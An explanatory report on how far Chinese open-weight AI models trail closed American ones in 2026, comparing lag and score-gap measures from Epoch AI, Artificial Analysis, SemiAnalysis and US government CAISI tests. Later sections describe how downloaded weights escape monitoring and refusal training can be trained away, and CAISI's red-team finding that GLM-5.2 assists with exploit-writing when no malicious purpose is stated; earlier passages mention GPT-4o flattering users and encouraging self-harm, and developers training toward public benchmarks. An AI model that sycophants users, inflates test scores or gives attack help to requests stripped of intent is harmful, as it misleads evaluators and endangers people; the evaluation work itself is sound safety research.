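# Chinese open-weight AI models at the frontier by the end of 2026, and what they mean for safety governance

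## The question and the terms it depends on

Anyone can download an open-weight AI model's weights, which are the learned numbers that make it work. A closed model stays on computers that its developer or a partner controls, and outsiders can only send it requests. During 2026 the leading American companies kept their strongest models closed, while companies in China published the most capable open-weight ones. Forecasters, governments and AI companies asked whether a Chinese developer would publish an open-weight model as capable as the best closed American ones before the year ended. The answer depends a good deal on what "as capable" means.

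### Weights, and what comes with them

A language model turns text into numbers, multiplies and adds them many times, and turns the result back into text. The weights are the numbers it multiplies by, and the largest published models have more than two trillion of them. During training, a computer repeatedly makes small adjustments to the weights to improve the output. Developing a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the research by an international group of experts. Copying the finished weights takes only a download. Someone with a copy can run the model and can also train it further, which changes what it does. The biggest models still need expensive hardware and skilled staff, so not everyone who can download one can run it at home.

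Closed models differ in how much access their developers allow. A company may keep a model entirely to itself, offer it inside a chat application, or sell access through an API, which lets other people's software send requests to the model. Some companies also let customers fine-tune a model (train it a little further for their own purposes) without giving them the weights.

Journalists and companies often call downloadable models "open source", which is usually an overstatement. The Open Source Initiative's *Open Source AI Definition 1.0* requires the weights, the code used to prepare the data and train the model, all the training data that the developer may lawfully share, and a detailed description of the rest. The terms of use must also leave people free to use, study, modify and share the system. Volunteers who tested existing models against the definition found that Pythia, from the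 research group EleutherAI, and OLMo, from the institute Ai2, met it. Meta's Llama 2 and Mistral's Mixtral did not, although anyone could download both. A user who has only the weights can run and modify a model but cannot retrace how its developer made it. Some licences also restrict commercial use, which constrains businesses more than criminals because the model runs whether or not the user obeys the licence.

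### The developers

Four Chinese developers matter here. DeepSeek, based in Hangzhou, belongs to the hedge fund High-Flyer. Moonshot AI, a Beijing start-up founded in 2023, makes the Kimi models, including Kimi K3 and Kimi K3.1 Pro. Z.ai, known abroad as Zhipu AI until 2025, grew out of Tsinghua University and makes the GLM models. The Qwen team is part of Alibaba, the e-commerce and cloud-computing group.

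Chinese models are usually compared with OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini models. Nathan Lambert, who builds open models at Ai2, names these companies as the top three American labs in *Open models in perpetual catch-up* (2026). Some comparisons add Meta and xAI.

"Open" and "closed" describe individual models, since companies move between the two. OpenAI published the weights of gpt-oss-120b in August 2025. For part of 2026, Alibaba kept its most capable Qwen models closed and released the weights of only smaller ones, according to *Qwen3.7-Max Adds Speed and Power*. It then released the weights of its next flagship, which *Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang* describes as a strategic shift. A Chinese company could therefore catch up with the American ones without settling the question, if it did not release its model's weights.

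### Why publication cannot be undone

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, one of its closed models. Outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI restored the previous version. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) compares that episode with the case of gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model that people were downloading more than three million times a month. If testers had found a similar fault in that model, OpenAI could have published a corrected version but could not have removed the old one from the machines of people who had already downloaded it.

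Websites that host weights, such as Hugging Face, can take a file down. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes this as a significant barrier to casual misusers, but a determined person can find a copy that someone saved or posted elsewhere. The publisher of an open-weight model also can't fix it for every user at once, as the owner of a closed model can, and has to rely on downstream developers to install the new version.

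Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) call open-weight releases "one-directional" in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, a document from the safety organisation Concordia AI and the model developer Z.ai. A developer that keeps a model closed can still release its weights later, but it cannot take them back once they are published.

*A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) lists what a host can do: monitor use, limit how fast a customer sends requests, notice odd activity, investigate abuse, cut off an account, improve the safeguards, and shut the model down. These are service-level safeguards, meaning protections run by whoever hosts the model. A developer that publishes a model's weights cannot apply them to copies that other people run. Model-level safeguards, such as a trained habit of refusing harmful requests, come with the weights, but people who hold the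 weights can often train them away.

Tse and colleagues point out that customers have also overridden the protections of hosted models through fine-tuning services, and have misused closed systems through their ordinary interfaces. But the company that hosts the model can still find the account and close it.

Much of the benefit of open weights also comes from the developer's loss of control over them. A hospital can run an open-weight model on its own machines without sending patients' data to anyone else. Speakers of a language that commercial developers neglect can adapt a model to their language. Researchers can study a model's internals, and Casper and colleagues credit DeepSeek's release of R1 with making independent safety research possible on a system near the frontier.

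A model's distance from the frontier matters for governance because it affects marginal risk, the harm a release adds to what people could already do with existing models and tools. Releasing a model much weaker than those already available adds little risk. Tse and colleagues propose scaling precautions accordingly, with light measures for a model well below the closed frontier, standard evaluations and shared safety guidance for one at parity, and the most intensive pre-release testing, including an outside audit, for one above it. This approach requires someone to decide which category each model belongs in. One objection is that a series of releases, each adding an acceptable amount of risk, can add up to a large increase in total risk.

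The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) treats the distance as time to prepare, which is a second practical reason to measure it. While an ability exists only in closed models, defenders can use those models to find and repair weaknesses before attackers get the same ability without the safeguards.

### Lag and score gap

People state the distance in months or in points. Both measures are usually based on a capability index, a single score that combines a model's results on many tests.

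An open-weight model's lag is the time between the date a closed model first scored as high or higher and the date the open model's weights were released. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) calculates this lag on the index of the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis. The score gap is the best closed model's score minus the best open-weight model's score on the same index and date. The research group Epoch AI publishes both figures for its own index, and its *Open-weight models* collects the lags it has measured over the years.

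An invented pair of models shows how far lag and score gap can diverge. Suppose Alder, a closed model, scores 50 at its release on 1 March, and its maker replaces it on 1 June with a version that scores 62. On 15 June another company publishes the weights of Birch, which scores 50. Birch's lag is three and a half months, because Alder first reached 50 on 1 March. Its score gap is 12 points, the full gain from Alder's update. Birch is both less than four months behind and a whole version behind, though the first description makes it sound closer.

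If Birch's history stayed the same, but Alder had reached 50 on 1 March of the previous year and the June update had raised it to just 52, Birch would be 2 points and fifteen and a half months behind.

The speed of the closed frontier determines how a lag in months converts to a gap in points. If the best closed score rose steadily by r points a month, a lag of L months would mean a gap of r × L points. But scores jump when companies release new models, so the conversion can be badly off in any particular week.

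A lag also measures past progress. Open-weight models took three and a half months to reach 50, a score closed models had already passed, but nobody knows in June how long they will take to reach 62. *How far behind are open models?* raises this difficulty with OpenAI's o1-preview, released in September 2024, and DeepSeek's R1, which later matched it. It is unclear whether the lag between them describes the situation at the first date or the second. The same essay notes that the lag can look longer if testers run more closed models than open ones. Test scores depend partly on luck, and the first model to pass a given score has probably had some, so running more closed models gives them more chances to pass it early by luck.

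### Four tests of "frontier-level"

Under the strictest reading, the *best-model test*, the new model must score at least as high as the best public closed model on a named index on the day people can download its weights. Birch falls 12 points short.

This test needs a definition of a tie. In Epoch AI's table of May 2026, the uncertainty interval around a recent model's score is typically about ten points wide, so a gap of two or three points may not reflect a real difference in ability. The result also depends on the choice of index. Lambert argues that an average can hide one dramatically bad result, and that the American labs have a better idea of which abilities matter than public benchmarks provide. If that is right, a model could pass on the index and still disappoint people who use it for hard work.

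The word "public" leaves out models that a company has built but not released. Including them would raise the bar by an amount that outsiders mostly cannot measure. For example, Epoch AI's table lists an unreleased mathematics system from Google DeepMind without an index score. A forecaster also needs to decide beforehand whether "public" covers models with a limited release, such as Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic gave to partner organisations in April 2026. A delay in releasing weights can also turn a pass into a fail. If Birch's maker had offered it as a service on 31 May, Birch would have tied with Alder that day, but by 15 June, when the weights appeared, it would have been 12 points short.

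The *one-company test* requires the model only to match the flagship of at least one leading American company. In effect, it compares the newcomer with the lowest-scoring flagship, while the best-model test uses the highest. If a second American company's best public model scored 49, Birch would pass. The result therefore depends on which companies count as leading, since adding one to the list can make the test easier but never harder. Unreleased models weaken the meaning of a pass, because a company that has not updated its product for months may have something much better in private. A few weeks between announcement and download matter less here than under the best-model test, because the newcomer can still pass if just one of the companies it has matched releases nothing better in that time.

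Under the *lag test*, a model is frontier-level if its lag is shorter than a limit, in months, fixed in advance. The choice of limit is a convention, and Birch passes with a limit of four months but fails with a limit of three. The lag test is not simply a looser version of the best-model test, because an open-weight model that ties with a closed leader released ten months ago has a score gap of zero but a lag of ten months, and so fails with either limit.

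Models exist before they are released, so the lag between two releases need not equal the lag between the two laboratories. If Alder's maker was already running it internally on 1 January, the maker had had the ability for five and a half months when Birch's weights came out, even though the product was newer. But Birch also existed before its release. Delays in publishing weights are easier to account for, because each day between a model's announcement and the day its weights can be downloaded adds a day to the lag.

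The *dangerous-capability test* measures one ability instead of using the general index, such as breaking into computer networks or helping someone make a biological weapon. A model could be well behind the frontier overall but level with it on the ability that worries a government, or the reverse. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, AISI compares models only on cyber tasks and warns readers not to infer anything about other abilities.

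This test needs a different kind of measurement. The published version of an open-weight model shows only the minimum it can do, because a capable group can train it further. Tse and colleagues want developers to measure the most that such a group could get out of the weights, but they accept that a closed model can be judged as its owner serves it, with monitoring and refusals in place. Unreleased and restricted models matter most for this test. A company may hold a model back because of what it can do, and a comparison with public models would then leave out the most relevant one.

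The time between a model's announcement and the release of its weights also gives some protection, because while the model runs only on its maker's service, the maker can watch for misuse and ban users. When AISI published its comparison, Moonshot had announced Kimi K3 but not yet released its weights, and the institute planned to evaluate the model once they were out. Z.ai let vetted security partners examine GLM-5.3 first, then widened access, and published the weights last. This test uses the date the weights become available to download, because the maker can't monitor downloaded copies or ban the people who use them.

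## Epoch AI's index and other broad measures of the gap

A test can usually distinguish better AI models from worse ones for only a few years, because every model fails it at first and every leading model passes it later. Tracking the lag for longer therefore requires combining many tests into one scale, as Epoch AI does with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). On the ECI, open-weight models were about four months behind the frontier in the first five months of 2026. Estimates from other measures range from two to ten months.

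### From many scores to one number

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, set out the method. They assume that each model has a single capability, C, and that each test has a difficulty, D, on the same scale. Each test also has a slope, α, which describes how sharply scores rise as capability increases. The expected score is then

score = σ(α × (C − D))

where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^−x) is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve running from 0 to 1. A model whose capability equals the test's difficulty gets 50%. Suppose a test has difficulty 2 and slope 3. A model with capability 2.5 should get 82%, a model at 3.5 should get 99%, and a model at 4.5 should get almost exactly 100%. The last two models are a full unit apart, but this test can hardly tell them apart.

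A program estimates C, D and α from the scores. It starts with the same values for every model and every test, then adjusts them all together until the predicted scores are as close as possible to the real ones. Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 tests, so about four fifths of the possible model-test pairs had no score. The method still works because the tests overlap in the models they cover. If models X and Y were scored on one test, and Y and Z on another, the program can place X and Z on the same scale even though they share no test.

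The units are arbitrary, since stretching or shifting the whole scale changes none of the predictions. Epoch AI fixes them by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. A model needs at least four test results to receive a score. The public index now draws on 41 tests, according to Epoch AI's overview.

Epoch AI uses two small models to illustrate the index's scale. GPT-5 nano scores 138.8 and solved 8% of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. GPT-5 mini scores about three points higher and solved 19% of FrontierMath and 78% of an easier set modelled on a school competition. Epoch AI calculates that the top score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released its first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering.

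A single score hides a model's strengths and weaknesses on particular tasks. Claude models, for example, did better on a coding test than their overall capability predicted, and worse on a test involving images. The score also depends on which tests are included. Ho and colleagues point out that splitting one test into two similar halves would double its weight.

Epoch AI also refits the whole index as results come in, which can change a model's score even if nobody has retested it. Kimi K2, from July 2025, scored 134.8 in the October 2025 table and 140.6 in the May 2026 table, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 stayed at 130 and 150.

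Epoch AI says that a ten-point rise should in theory be equally impressive anywhere on the scale. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* objects that the intervals, like those of IQ, come from modelling assumptions, so the step from 150 to 160 need not be the same amount of ability as the step from 130 to 140. This problem affects score gaps more than the lag of a particular model, which depends only on the order of the scores.

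### The estimates of October 2025 and May 2026

For its October estimate, Epoch AI plotted two lines from January 2023, one for the best score so far by any model and one for the best score so far by an open-weight model. The horizontal distance between the lines gave the lag, and the vertical distance gave the score gap. The lag averaged 3.5 months across the range of scores, with a 90% confidence interval of 1.1 to 5.3 months. The headline figure was three months. The score gap averaged 7 points, with an interval of 0 to 14.

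The gap has varied widely around the average. DeepSeek-V2 took about 14 months to match GPT-4. Llama 3.1-405B, which Meta released in July 2024, was level with the best closed model until OpenAI released o1-mini that September.

In May 2026 Epoch AI instead measured the gap for each day from 1 January to 28 May. It took the best open-weight model available that day and looked for the last date on which the overall leader was not significantly better. To judge significance, it drew scores at random from its dataset, with repeats allowed, and refitted the index to each sample. It considered an open-weight model to have plausibly caught up with an older leader if the open-weight model came out ahead in at least 5% of the samples.

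This gave an average lag of four months and an average score gap of 8 points, with a 90% interval of 7 to 11. The lag rises to six months if the open-weight model's best estimate must exceed the closed model's.

The 5% rule is generous, because an open-weight model can lose in nineteen samples out of twenty and still count as having caught up. Erratic results also help a model qualify, because they make it harder to distinguish from a better one.

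The two headline figures, a four-month lag and an 8-point gap, also don't match well. At 14 points a year, four months of progress is less than 5 points, while 8 points takes nearly seven months. Epoch AI compares the 8 points to the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released eight and a half months apart. The mismatch probably arises because the 5% rule shortens the lag but doesn't change the score gap, so the six-month figure is a better match for the 8 points.

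Epoch AI calls the May estimate slightly larger than October's, but it's hard to tell whether the gap itself widened. Four months is well within October's interval. The October method also left out scores that open-weight models had not yet reached, whereas the daily count keeps growing until a better open-weight model appears.

The October average included Meta's models, so it was not purely a measure of Chinese developers either. Epoch AI also compared Chinese with American models, whether or not their weights were public, and found that Chinese models had trailed by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of 4 to 14 months.

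Epoch AI's later estimates, through October 2026, cover narrower abilities. Open-weight models trailed by about seven months at judging furniture assembly from photographs and by six to seven months on cyber tasks. The general four-month figure therefore predates Kimi K3 and Kimi K3.1 Pro. However, thezvi reports in *On Kimi K3* that a preliminary, unofficial ECI score puts Kimi K3 exactly on the existing Chinese trend line.

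### How one release moves the gap

Moonshot released Kimi K2.6 on 20 April 2026, and Epoch AI scored it at 151.6. The first closed model in the May table with at least that score is Google's Gemini 3 Pro, at 153.5, released on 18 November 2025. Kimi K2.6 therefore lagged by 153 days, or five months.

The best closed model on 20 April was GPT-5.4 Pro, which scored 157.7, 6.1 points above Kimi K2.6. Three days later OpenAI released GPT-5.5, which scored 158.2, and GPT-5.5 Pro, which scored 159.4. Kimi K2.6 was then 6.6 points behind the standard version and 7.8 behind the Pro version. Its lag stayed at five months because Gemini 3 Pro was still the first closed model to have scored at least as high.

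The same table shows what happened over the preceding months.

| Date in 2026 | New leader | Best open-weight score | Best closed score | Score gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 January | none (start of Epoch AI's window) | 146.5 | 154.2 | 7.7 |
| 27 January | Kimi K2.5 (open-weight) | 148.2 | 154.2 | 6.0 |
| 5 February | GPT-5.3 Codex (closed) | 148.2 | 155.9 | 7.7 |
| 19 February | Gemini 3.1 Pro (closed) | 148.2 | 156.6 | 8.4 |
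| 5 March | GPT-5.4 Pro (closed) | 148.2 | 157.7 | 9.5 |
| 20 April | Kimi K2.6 (open-weight) | 151.6 | 157.7 | 6.1 |
| 23 April | GPT-5.5 Pro (closed) | 151.6 | 159.4 | 7.8 |

These figures leave out GLM-5.1 because Epoch AI's table does not record whether the model's weights were public. Between 7 April and the appearance of Kimi K2.6, including it would cut the gap to 7.8 points. The average gap, weighted by days, is about 8 points with or without GLM-5.1, in line with Epoch AI's published figure.

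The gap widens in small steps, because several American companies take turns raising the closed record, and then drops when one open-weight model comes out. It was more than 50% wider in late March than on 20 April. Most leads at the top of the index are short. GPT-4 led for about a year, but Epoch AI finds that the second-longest lead, by OpenAI's o1, lasted only a little over three months.

The lag swings even more when measured daily. On 19 April the best open-weight score was still below that of GPT-5, which OpenAI had released 255 days earlier, so by this count open-weight models were more than eight months behind. A new open-weight record on 20 April cut the lag to five months. It then grew by one day every day, as it always does until the next open-weight record.

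The comparisons above assume exact scores, but the scores are uncertain. Epoch AI's interval is 148.4 to 159.3 for Kimi K2.6, 150.8 to 161.4 for Gemini 3 Pro, 155.1 to 165.4 for GPT-5.4 Pro, and 155.8 to 167.5 for GPT-5.5 Pro. If Kimi K2.6 belonged at the bottom of its interval and the other scores were right, the first closed model above it would be GPT-5, and Kimi K2.6's lag would be more than eight months. If it belonged at the top, it would have beaten every closed model in the table on the day it came out. These two cases somewhat exaggerate the uncertainty, because errors in the index can move many models' scores together. Epoch AI accounts for this by comparing two models within the same random sample. Still, a single model's lag is weak evidence for any claim about a difference of a month or two.

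### Private tests and public ones

Epoch AI warns that its estimate may be too favorable to open-weight models, which tend to do worse on private tests. Anyone can see the questions in a public test, including the people who train models. WeirdML is a private test of machine-learning programming, and in spring 2026 its team tried to measure the difference.

They used 17 tests, nine public and eight private. On most of them, they set a threshold at every five percentage points and found the first closed model and the first open-weight model to cross each one. The number of months between the two releases was one data point, and they collected about 110. Many tests had no result for an important model, so Claude Opus 4.7 judged whether the missing result would probably have changed the answer. The team overruled some of these judgements, each time to keep a data point that Claude would have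 dropped.

They found a lag of 8 to 10 months on private tests and 4 to 6 months on public ones. Both lags were shortest around January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1, and have grown since. Restricting the comparison to Chinese open-weight models lengthened the lag before mid-2024 but made almost no difference from then on.

The obvious explanation is that developers of open-weight models train towards public tests more than closed developers do. Test questions can end up in the training data (contamination), or a developer can train a model on tasks that closely resemble the test. Both raise the score more than the ability. The team suspects, though it calls this speculation, that the lag on real work is even longer, because the big closed developers have more varied data and more feedback from business customers.

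I would not put the whole difference down to training on tests, though.

Three of the private tests make up the study's "reasoning" category, which has the longest lag, so the effect of secrecy is hard to separate from the effect of the subject. Testers who want to keep their questions secret also tend to run Chinese models through outside hosts that promise not to keep data, and a host can run a model badly without anyone noticing. Some of the private tests are also not fully private. OpenAI had access to FrontierMath material, and ARC-AGI puzzle questions pass through the closed companies' own services. Bad hosting and leaks to closed developers would both make the lag on private tests look longer than it is, so 8 to 10 months may be somewhat too high.

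### The Artificial Analysis index

Artificial Analysis builds its Intelligence Index from current, difficult tests, including graduate-level science questions, the specialist questions of Humanity's Last Exam, and tasks that a model carries out through a command line. The firm sometimes changes the set of tests and issues a new version of the index, and scores from different versions are not comparable.

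Kimi K2.6's score shows the effect. Artificial Analysis' *Recent open weights model launches* (2026) had it tied with Xiaomi's MiMo V2.5 Pro as the best open-weight model on 30 April, at 54 points, 6 behind GPT-5.5. When yaroslavvb collected scores from version 4.1 of the index in mid-June, the best open-weight model was the newer GLM-5.2, at 51. Kimi K2.6's score must have dropped by at least about three points, presumably because the index had changed.

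Version 5 followed on 27 October 2026, with two new tests and three upgraded ones. For the first time, most of the index is based on private datasets. If open-weight models do worse on private tests, they should tend to look further behind on version 5 than on earlier versions.

On version 4.1, yaroslavvb found a lag of 3.4 months for GLM-5.2, which matched GPT-5.4. Lags ranged from 2.2 months for DeepSeek V4 Pro to 9.8 months for DeepSeek V3 in December 2024. GLM-5.2 was still 9 points behind the best closed model, Claude Fable 5.

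The gap's recent shortening depends partly on which index is used. *How far do open weights trail the frontier* recalculates a similar chart with ECI scores and gets a meaningfully different curve. Its author suspects that the Artificial Analysis version "seems to weirdly collapse at the end" because it lacks Epoch AI's logistic model.

### The SemiAnalysis comparison

*Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026), published by the research firm SemiAnalysis on 21 August, divides the history of language models into three eras: early scaling, reasoning, and agentic work, in which a model carries out long tasks with software tools. The firm chose separate tests for each era rather than a single long-running scale, ran most of them itself, and averaged the results. It then measured how long open-weight models took to match the closed model that started each era.

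OpenAI's o1-preview began the reasoning era in September 2024, and an updated DeepSeek R1 matched it 8.5 months later. In the agentic era, Kimi K2.6 passed Claude Opus 4.5 after 4.8 months, and GLM-5.2 passed GPT-5.2 after six. Cloutier and colleagues conclude that the catch-up time halves with each era.

Three eras are few for a trend, and the halving depends on which closed model marks the start of the agentic era. They chose Opus 4.5 because of its reliability in use, but GPT-5.2 scored higher on their tests. If the era starts with GPT-5.2 instead, the time fell from 8.5 months to six, a drop of less than a third. The measure is also a poor guide to how far open models trail the newest closed ones, since GPT-5.5 was already out when GLM-5.2 passed GPT-5.2.

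Cloutier and colleagues argue that long delays between training and release are not new. GPT-4 finished training 218 days before its release, compared with an estimated 114 days for the model behind Claude Fable 5. This is their response to the objection that closed developers now spend longer on safety testing, which would delay their releases and make the catch-up look faster. They are more worried about the benchmarks. Kimi K3 may score higher than Fable 5 on their composite, but they still prefer Fable 5 for daily work, partly because of the software Anthropic has built around it.

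### Why the estimates disagree

The estimates disagree partly because they measure the lag at different times. The lags from yaroslavvb and SemiAnalysis apply to the day an open-weight model catches up, when the lag is shortest. Epoch AI's May estimate also counts the days between catch-ups. DeepSeek V4 Pro's lag of 2.2 months would have grown to nearly four months by the time GLM-5.2 came out, if no other open-weight model had overtaken it first.

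The choice of tests affects the measured gap at least as much. In April, Artificial Analysis found the three leading open-weight models within 8 points of GPT-5.5 on its overall index, but they scored 4 to 12% on research-level physics problems, against 27% for GPT-5.5. On a hard set of command-line tasks, they scored 43 to 46%, against 61%. Including more tests like these in an index would widen the gap, while including more of the tests that open-weight developers have practised on would narrow it.

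Scores can also depend on how long testers let a model think before it answers. In Epoch AI's October table, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 138.0 without extended thinking and 142.4 with it. At 14 points a year, that difference equals almost four months of progress, as much as the whole lag Epoch AI reported in May. GPT-5 scored lower at high effort (148.5) than at medium effort (150.0), probably because of noise. The May table hides these differences because it gives each model one score across its settings. Ho and colleagues add that results depend on the prompt and on the software around the model, and that the outside leaderboards in their data generally do not use the same software for every model.

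## US government tests of DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2

In May 2026, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) estimated that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the leading American models (CAISI, 2026), twice Epoch AI's estimate of four months. DeepSeek's own results for the same model imply a lag of about two months. CAISI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in the Department of Commerce. According to NIST, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick re-established the US AI Safety Institute as CAISI in June 2025, and NIST uses the name CAISSI in its latest notices.

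### How CAISI puts models on one scale

CAISI uses a form of item response theory, which psychologists developed for exams. When a class sits an exam, the pattern of right and wrong answers tells the examiner which students are strong and also which questions are hard. CAISI treats models as the students and individual tasks as the questions. As in Epoch AI's index, abilities and difficulties share one scale. A model of ability θ solves a task of difficulty δ with probability

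p = σ(θ − δ)

where σ is the logistic function from Epoch AI's formula. CAISI leaves out the slope, so every task separates strong models from weak ones equally sharply. It also fits the formula to single tasks, while Epoch AI works with a model's overall score on each test.

CAISI reports ability on a scale like chess ratings, where a 400-point lead multiplies the odds of success by ten. Odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so a 50% chance means odds of 1. A 200-point lead multiplies the odds by about 3.16, the square root of ten. If the weaker model has a 50% chance of succeeding at a task, the stronger one has odds of 3.16 to 1, or a 76% chance. The same lead raises a 10% chance to about 26%, but a 95% chance only to about 98%.

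These percentages apply to one task at a time. A whole test usually includes tasks that are easy for both models and tasks that neither can do, so a 200-point lead tends to make less difference to the total score.

CAISI weights all areas of ability equally, and all tests within an area equally. For multi-step tasks, it runs every model in the same software, with the same budget of tokens (the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes).

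### Nine tests of DeepSeek V4 Pro

For the May evaluation, CAISI ran DeepSeek V4 Pro on nine tests in five areas. The scores below are percentages.

| Area | Test | V4 Pro | Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber | CTF-Archive-Diamond | 32 | 46 | 71 |
| Software | SWE-Bench Verified | 74 | 79 | 81 |
| Software | PortBench | 44 | 60 | 78 |
| Science | FrontierScience | 74 | 72 | 79 |
| Science | GPQA-Diamond | 90 | 91 | 96 |
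| Abstract reasoning | ARC-AGI-2 (semi-private) | 46 | 63 | 79 |
| Mathematics | OTIS-AIME 2025 | 97 | 92 | 100 |
| Mathematics | PUMaC 2024 | 96 | 95 | 96 |
| Mathematics | SMT 2025 | 96 | 94 | 99 |

On the combined scale, V4 Pro scored 800, Anthropic's Opus 4.6 scored 999 and GPT-5.5 scored 1260. Opus 4.6 leads V4 Pro by almost exactly the 200 points in the example above. GPT-5.5's lead of 460 points multiplies the odds of solving a task by about 14, so it should solve 93% of the tasks that V4 Pro has an even chance of solving.

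The eight-month figure comes from CAISI's finding that V4 Pro was about level with GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025. CAISI also fitted a trend line through each country's leading models and wrote that the American line tends to be roughly eight months ahead. It did not say in its text that the gap was widening.

Sampling error is too small to explain the difference between the eight-month and two-month estimates of V4 Pro's lag. The 95% interval for V4 Pro's score is plus or minus 28 points. If the right score for GPT-5 is about 800, the American frontier rose 460 points in the eight and a half months between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, or about 54 points a month. At that rate, an error of 28 points would change the lag by only about two weeks.

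The choice of tests matters far more. The results in DeepSeek's technical report put V4 Pro roughly level with Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, both about two months old at the time. In CAISI's results, V4 Pro is also roughly level with Opus 4.6 on six of the nine tests, averaging 87.8% to Opus's 87.2%. It trails by 14 to 17 points on the other three, CTF-Archive-Diamond, PortBench and ARC-AGI-2, none of which DeepSeek's report included.

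CAISI's weighting makes those three tests count for more. A plain average of all nine tests puts V4 Pro 4.8 points behind Opus 4.6, but weighting each area equally widens the gap to 7.7, because the cyber and abstract-reasoning tests are each the only one in their area, while the three mathematics tests share one. These figures are only a rough guide, since CAISI's actual fit works on single tasks and includes older tests. Weighting areas equally is reasonable, because otherwise an evaluator could raise V4 Pro's standing just by adding a fourth mathematics contest.

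A single ability score does not describe a model like V4 Pro well. V4 Pro scored higher than Opus 4.6 on all three mathematics tests, although Opus 4.6's 199-point overall lead should give it the advantage on every task. The eight-month lag is an average over abilities on which V4 Pro is much further behind and others on which it is hardly behind.

CAISI's December 2025 evaluation of Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking had shown a similar pattern. The model scored 93.1% on problems from the 2025 Stanford Math Tournament (SMT 2025), slightly above GPT-5's 91.8%, but 40.0% on the cyber test Cybench, where GPT-5 scored 73.5%.

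### GLM-5.2 in July

Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) describes it as probably the most capable open-weight model at its release, with overall abilities similar to those of GPT-5.2. OpenAI had released GPT-5.2 in December 2025, so the lag was about six months. Cloutier and colleagues at SemiAnalysis used different tests and found the same lag between the two models. On cyber tasks, CAISI found GLM-5.2 similar to Opus 4.6, which was released in February 2026, a lag of about four months. Both estimates assume that no other closed model had reached the same level earlier.

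The drop from eight months to six is weak evidence that the gap was closing, because the tests changed. The July tests left out ARC-AGI-2, on which V4 Pro had trailed badly, and added a cyber test called ExploitBench. V4 Pro's lag might have been different on the July tests.

CAISI published these scores, again in percent:

| Test | GLM-5.2 | V4 Pro | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
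| ExploitBench | 21.4 | not run | 38.1 | 40.7 | 57.2 |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | 39.3 | 32 | 48.4 | 70.5 | 65.6 |
| PortBench | 41.7 | 43.8 | 60.7 | 78.0 | 80.1 |
| SWE-Bench Verified | 75.3 | 73.6 | 87.1 | 81.0 | 89.6 |
| FrontierScience | 74.5 | 73.5 | 79.5 | 79.0 | 83.0 |
| GPQA-Diamond | 91.4 | 90.4 | 90.9 | 95.5 | 92.9 |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 | 98.6 | 97.1 | 97.1 | 100.0 | 99.5 |
| PUMaC 2024 | 95.5 | 96.4 | 97.3 | 96.4 | 97.7 |
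| SMT 2025 | 97.8 | 95.7 | 95.7 | 98.7 | 95.0 |

The mathematics tests no longer separate these models. All five score between 95% and 100% on every test, and GLM-5.2 beats Mythos Preview on SMT 2025. The tests are also short, and each of the 30 problems on OTIS-AIME is worth more than three percentage points. With scores this close to the maximum, open-weight models would appear to have caught up in mathematics even if the closed models had since become much better.

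PortBench still leaves plenty of room for higher scores. CAISI wrote the test and has not published the questions. Models must rewrite working command-line programs in another programming language, and CAISI measures the share of hidden test cases that the new versions pass. GLM-5.2 passed 41.7%, about half of Mythos Preview's share.

SWE-Bench Verified also tests software engineering, but unlike PortBench, it is public. Its tasks are real faults that users reported in well-known open-source projects. GLM-5.2 trails GPT-5.5 by 6 points on SWE-Bench Verified and by 36 on PortBench. Training on public problems could explain some of the difference between these gaps. But porting a whole program is also a different task from repairing one fault, so comparing the two tests can't show how much of the difference comes from keeping PortBench private.

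Z.ai advertised GLM-5.2 as roughly between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 in coding ability. CAISI agreed that it was probably the strongest open-weight model for coding, but found it significantly weaker than the older Opus 4.6 on PortBench.

CAISI judged GLM-5.2 "similar to Opus 4.6" on cyber tasks, but GLM-5.2 scored lower on CTF-Archive-Diamond, a set of 285 hard exercises in which a model must break into a program to find a hidden piece of text. GLM-5.2 scored 39.3%, while Opus 4.6 had scored 46% in May. CAISI based its judgement on a separate fit for cyber tasks, which also uses ExploitBench and two older tests.

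### Refusals, biology questions and hijacked agents

CAISI also tested whether GLM-5.2 would refuse to help with an attack, and found that this depended heavily on how the request looked. The first test used 30 requests with an openly malicious or unauthorised purpose, such as writing an attack program or evading a common defence. GLM-5.2 refused most of them, even when CAISI used the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get past a model's refusals. When the model did respond to a jailbreak, its answer often had less relevant detail than its answer to the plain request.

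In the second test, GLM-5.2 attempted ten tasks from ExploitBench, in which a model writes software that exploits a known flaw. It worked on them for up to 300 turns and never refused. Refusing every such task would hinder defenders, who might make the same request to find out how serious a flaw is. But an attacker could apparently get help just by not mentioning a malicious purpose.

GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biology questions less often than the other Chinese models in the test but much more often than the American ones. Its answers also had more relevant detail than the American models' answers. CAISI measured how often the models answered and how much detail they gave, but did not check whether the answers were correct, so the test cannot establish how much an answer would help someone make a weapon.

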